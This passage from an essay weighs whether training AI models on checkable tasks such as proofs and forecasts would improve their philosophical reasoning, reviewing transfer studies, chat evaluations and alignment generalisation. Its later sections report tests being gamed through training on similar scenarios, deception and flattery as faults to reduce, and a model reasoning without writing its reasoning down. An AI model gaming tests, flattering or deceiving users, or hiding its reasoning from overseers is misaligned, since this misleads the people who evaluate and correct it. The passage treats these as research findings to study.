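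Prinzing and Vazquez also found transfer from open questions to checkable ones among philosophy majors. Neither study gives much evidence of transfer from checkable questions to open ones, which Shulman's plan depends on.

Developers can also carry over a training method instead of a skill. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) has models reason in writing before they answer chat prompts, as DeepSeek's models did with mathematics, and a reward model scores the response. Developers who used this method for philosophy would again face the problem of finding good graders.

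### Is a chat reply like a philosophical argument?

Chat resembles philosophy in having no answer key and allowing many good answers to the same question, but it is a poor substitute in most other ways. Someone who asks for help planning a science lesson can tell fairly soon whether the reply is useful, but nobody can test a theory of personal identity by putting it to use. Philosophy was also at most a small part of the training. About two thirds of the chat prompts were about technology, the arts, lifestyle, business or education, and no other subject made up more than 7.4%.

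The larger problem is that the chat tests measure which reply a judge prefers. A reward model that has learned people's preferences trains a model for nearly the same thing, so the chat-trained model's higher scores aren't surprising. When Yin and colleagues used a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, that model's lead over the mathematics-trained one on Arena-Hard shrank from 15 points to 8. If practice on proofs had made a model's arguments sounder but no more pleasant to read, these tests could easily have missed it, and they could also have missed it if the reward model had made the arguments worse. The results are better evidence about how to produce answers that people like than about philosophical competence.

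Training a model on some moral questions doesn't guarantee that it will improve on others either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a model for its arguments about dilemmas from novels, and it became no better at picking the moral of a fable, even though those two tasks are much more alike than algebra and population ethics.

A more direct experiment would be to train a larger model, one able to write a decent essay, on proofs and forecasts alone, and ask philosophers to compare its essays from before and after the training. The philosophers would need to mark specific faults, such as an equivocation or an unanswered objection, so that a change of style didn't decide the result. The training would not take much compute, since each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4B model took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

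### Will the rules survive the change of subject?

Even perfect rules of reasoning are useless if the AI stops following them when it does philosophy. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become smarter, they meet situations less and less like those in their training, and the values they learned there may not carry over.

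Experience with AI companies' own models gives some reason to worry. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, describes how training on scenarios like those in a test can improve the test result without improving behaviour in separate audits, so the test is no longer a useful warning. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better in *Teaching Claude Why*. This result suggests that Shulman's AIs should learn why their rules are good as well as practise following them.

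Some fixes carry over to new settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. These results are encouraging, but each fault already had a public test, so the agents could see whether a method was working. It would be much harder to detect that an AI reasoned carelessly about ethics if it reasoned carefully about physics.

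Reading the AI's reasoning would help a developer tell whether the constitution's rules influenced its conclusion, as long as the AI writes that reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer might then be unable to tell from an essay alone whether the rules influenced its conclusion, even if the essay follows all of them.
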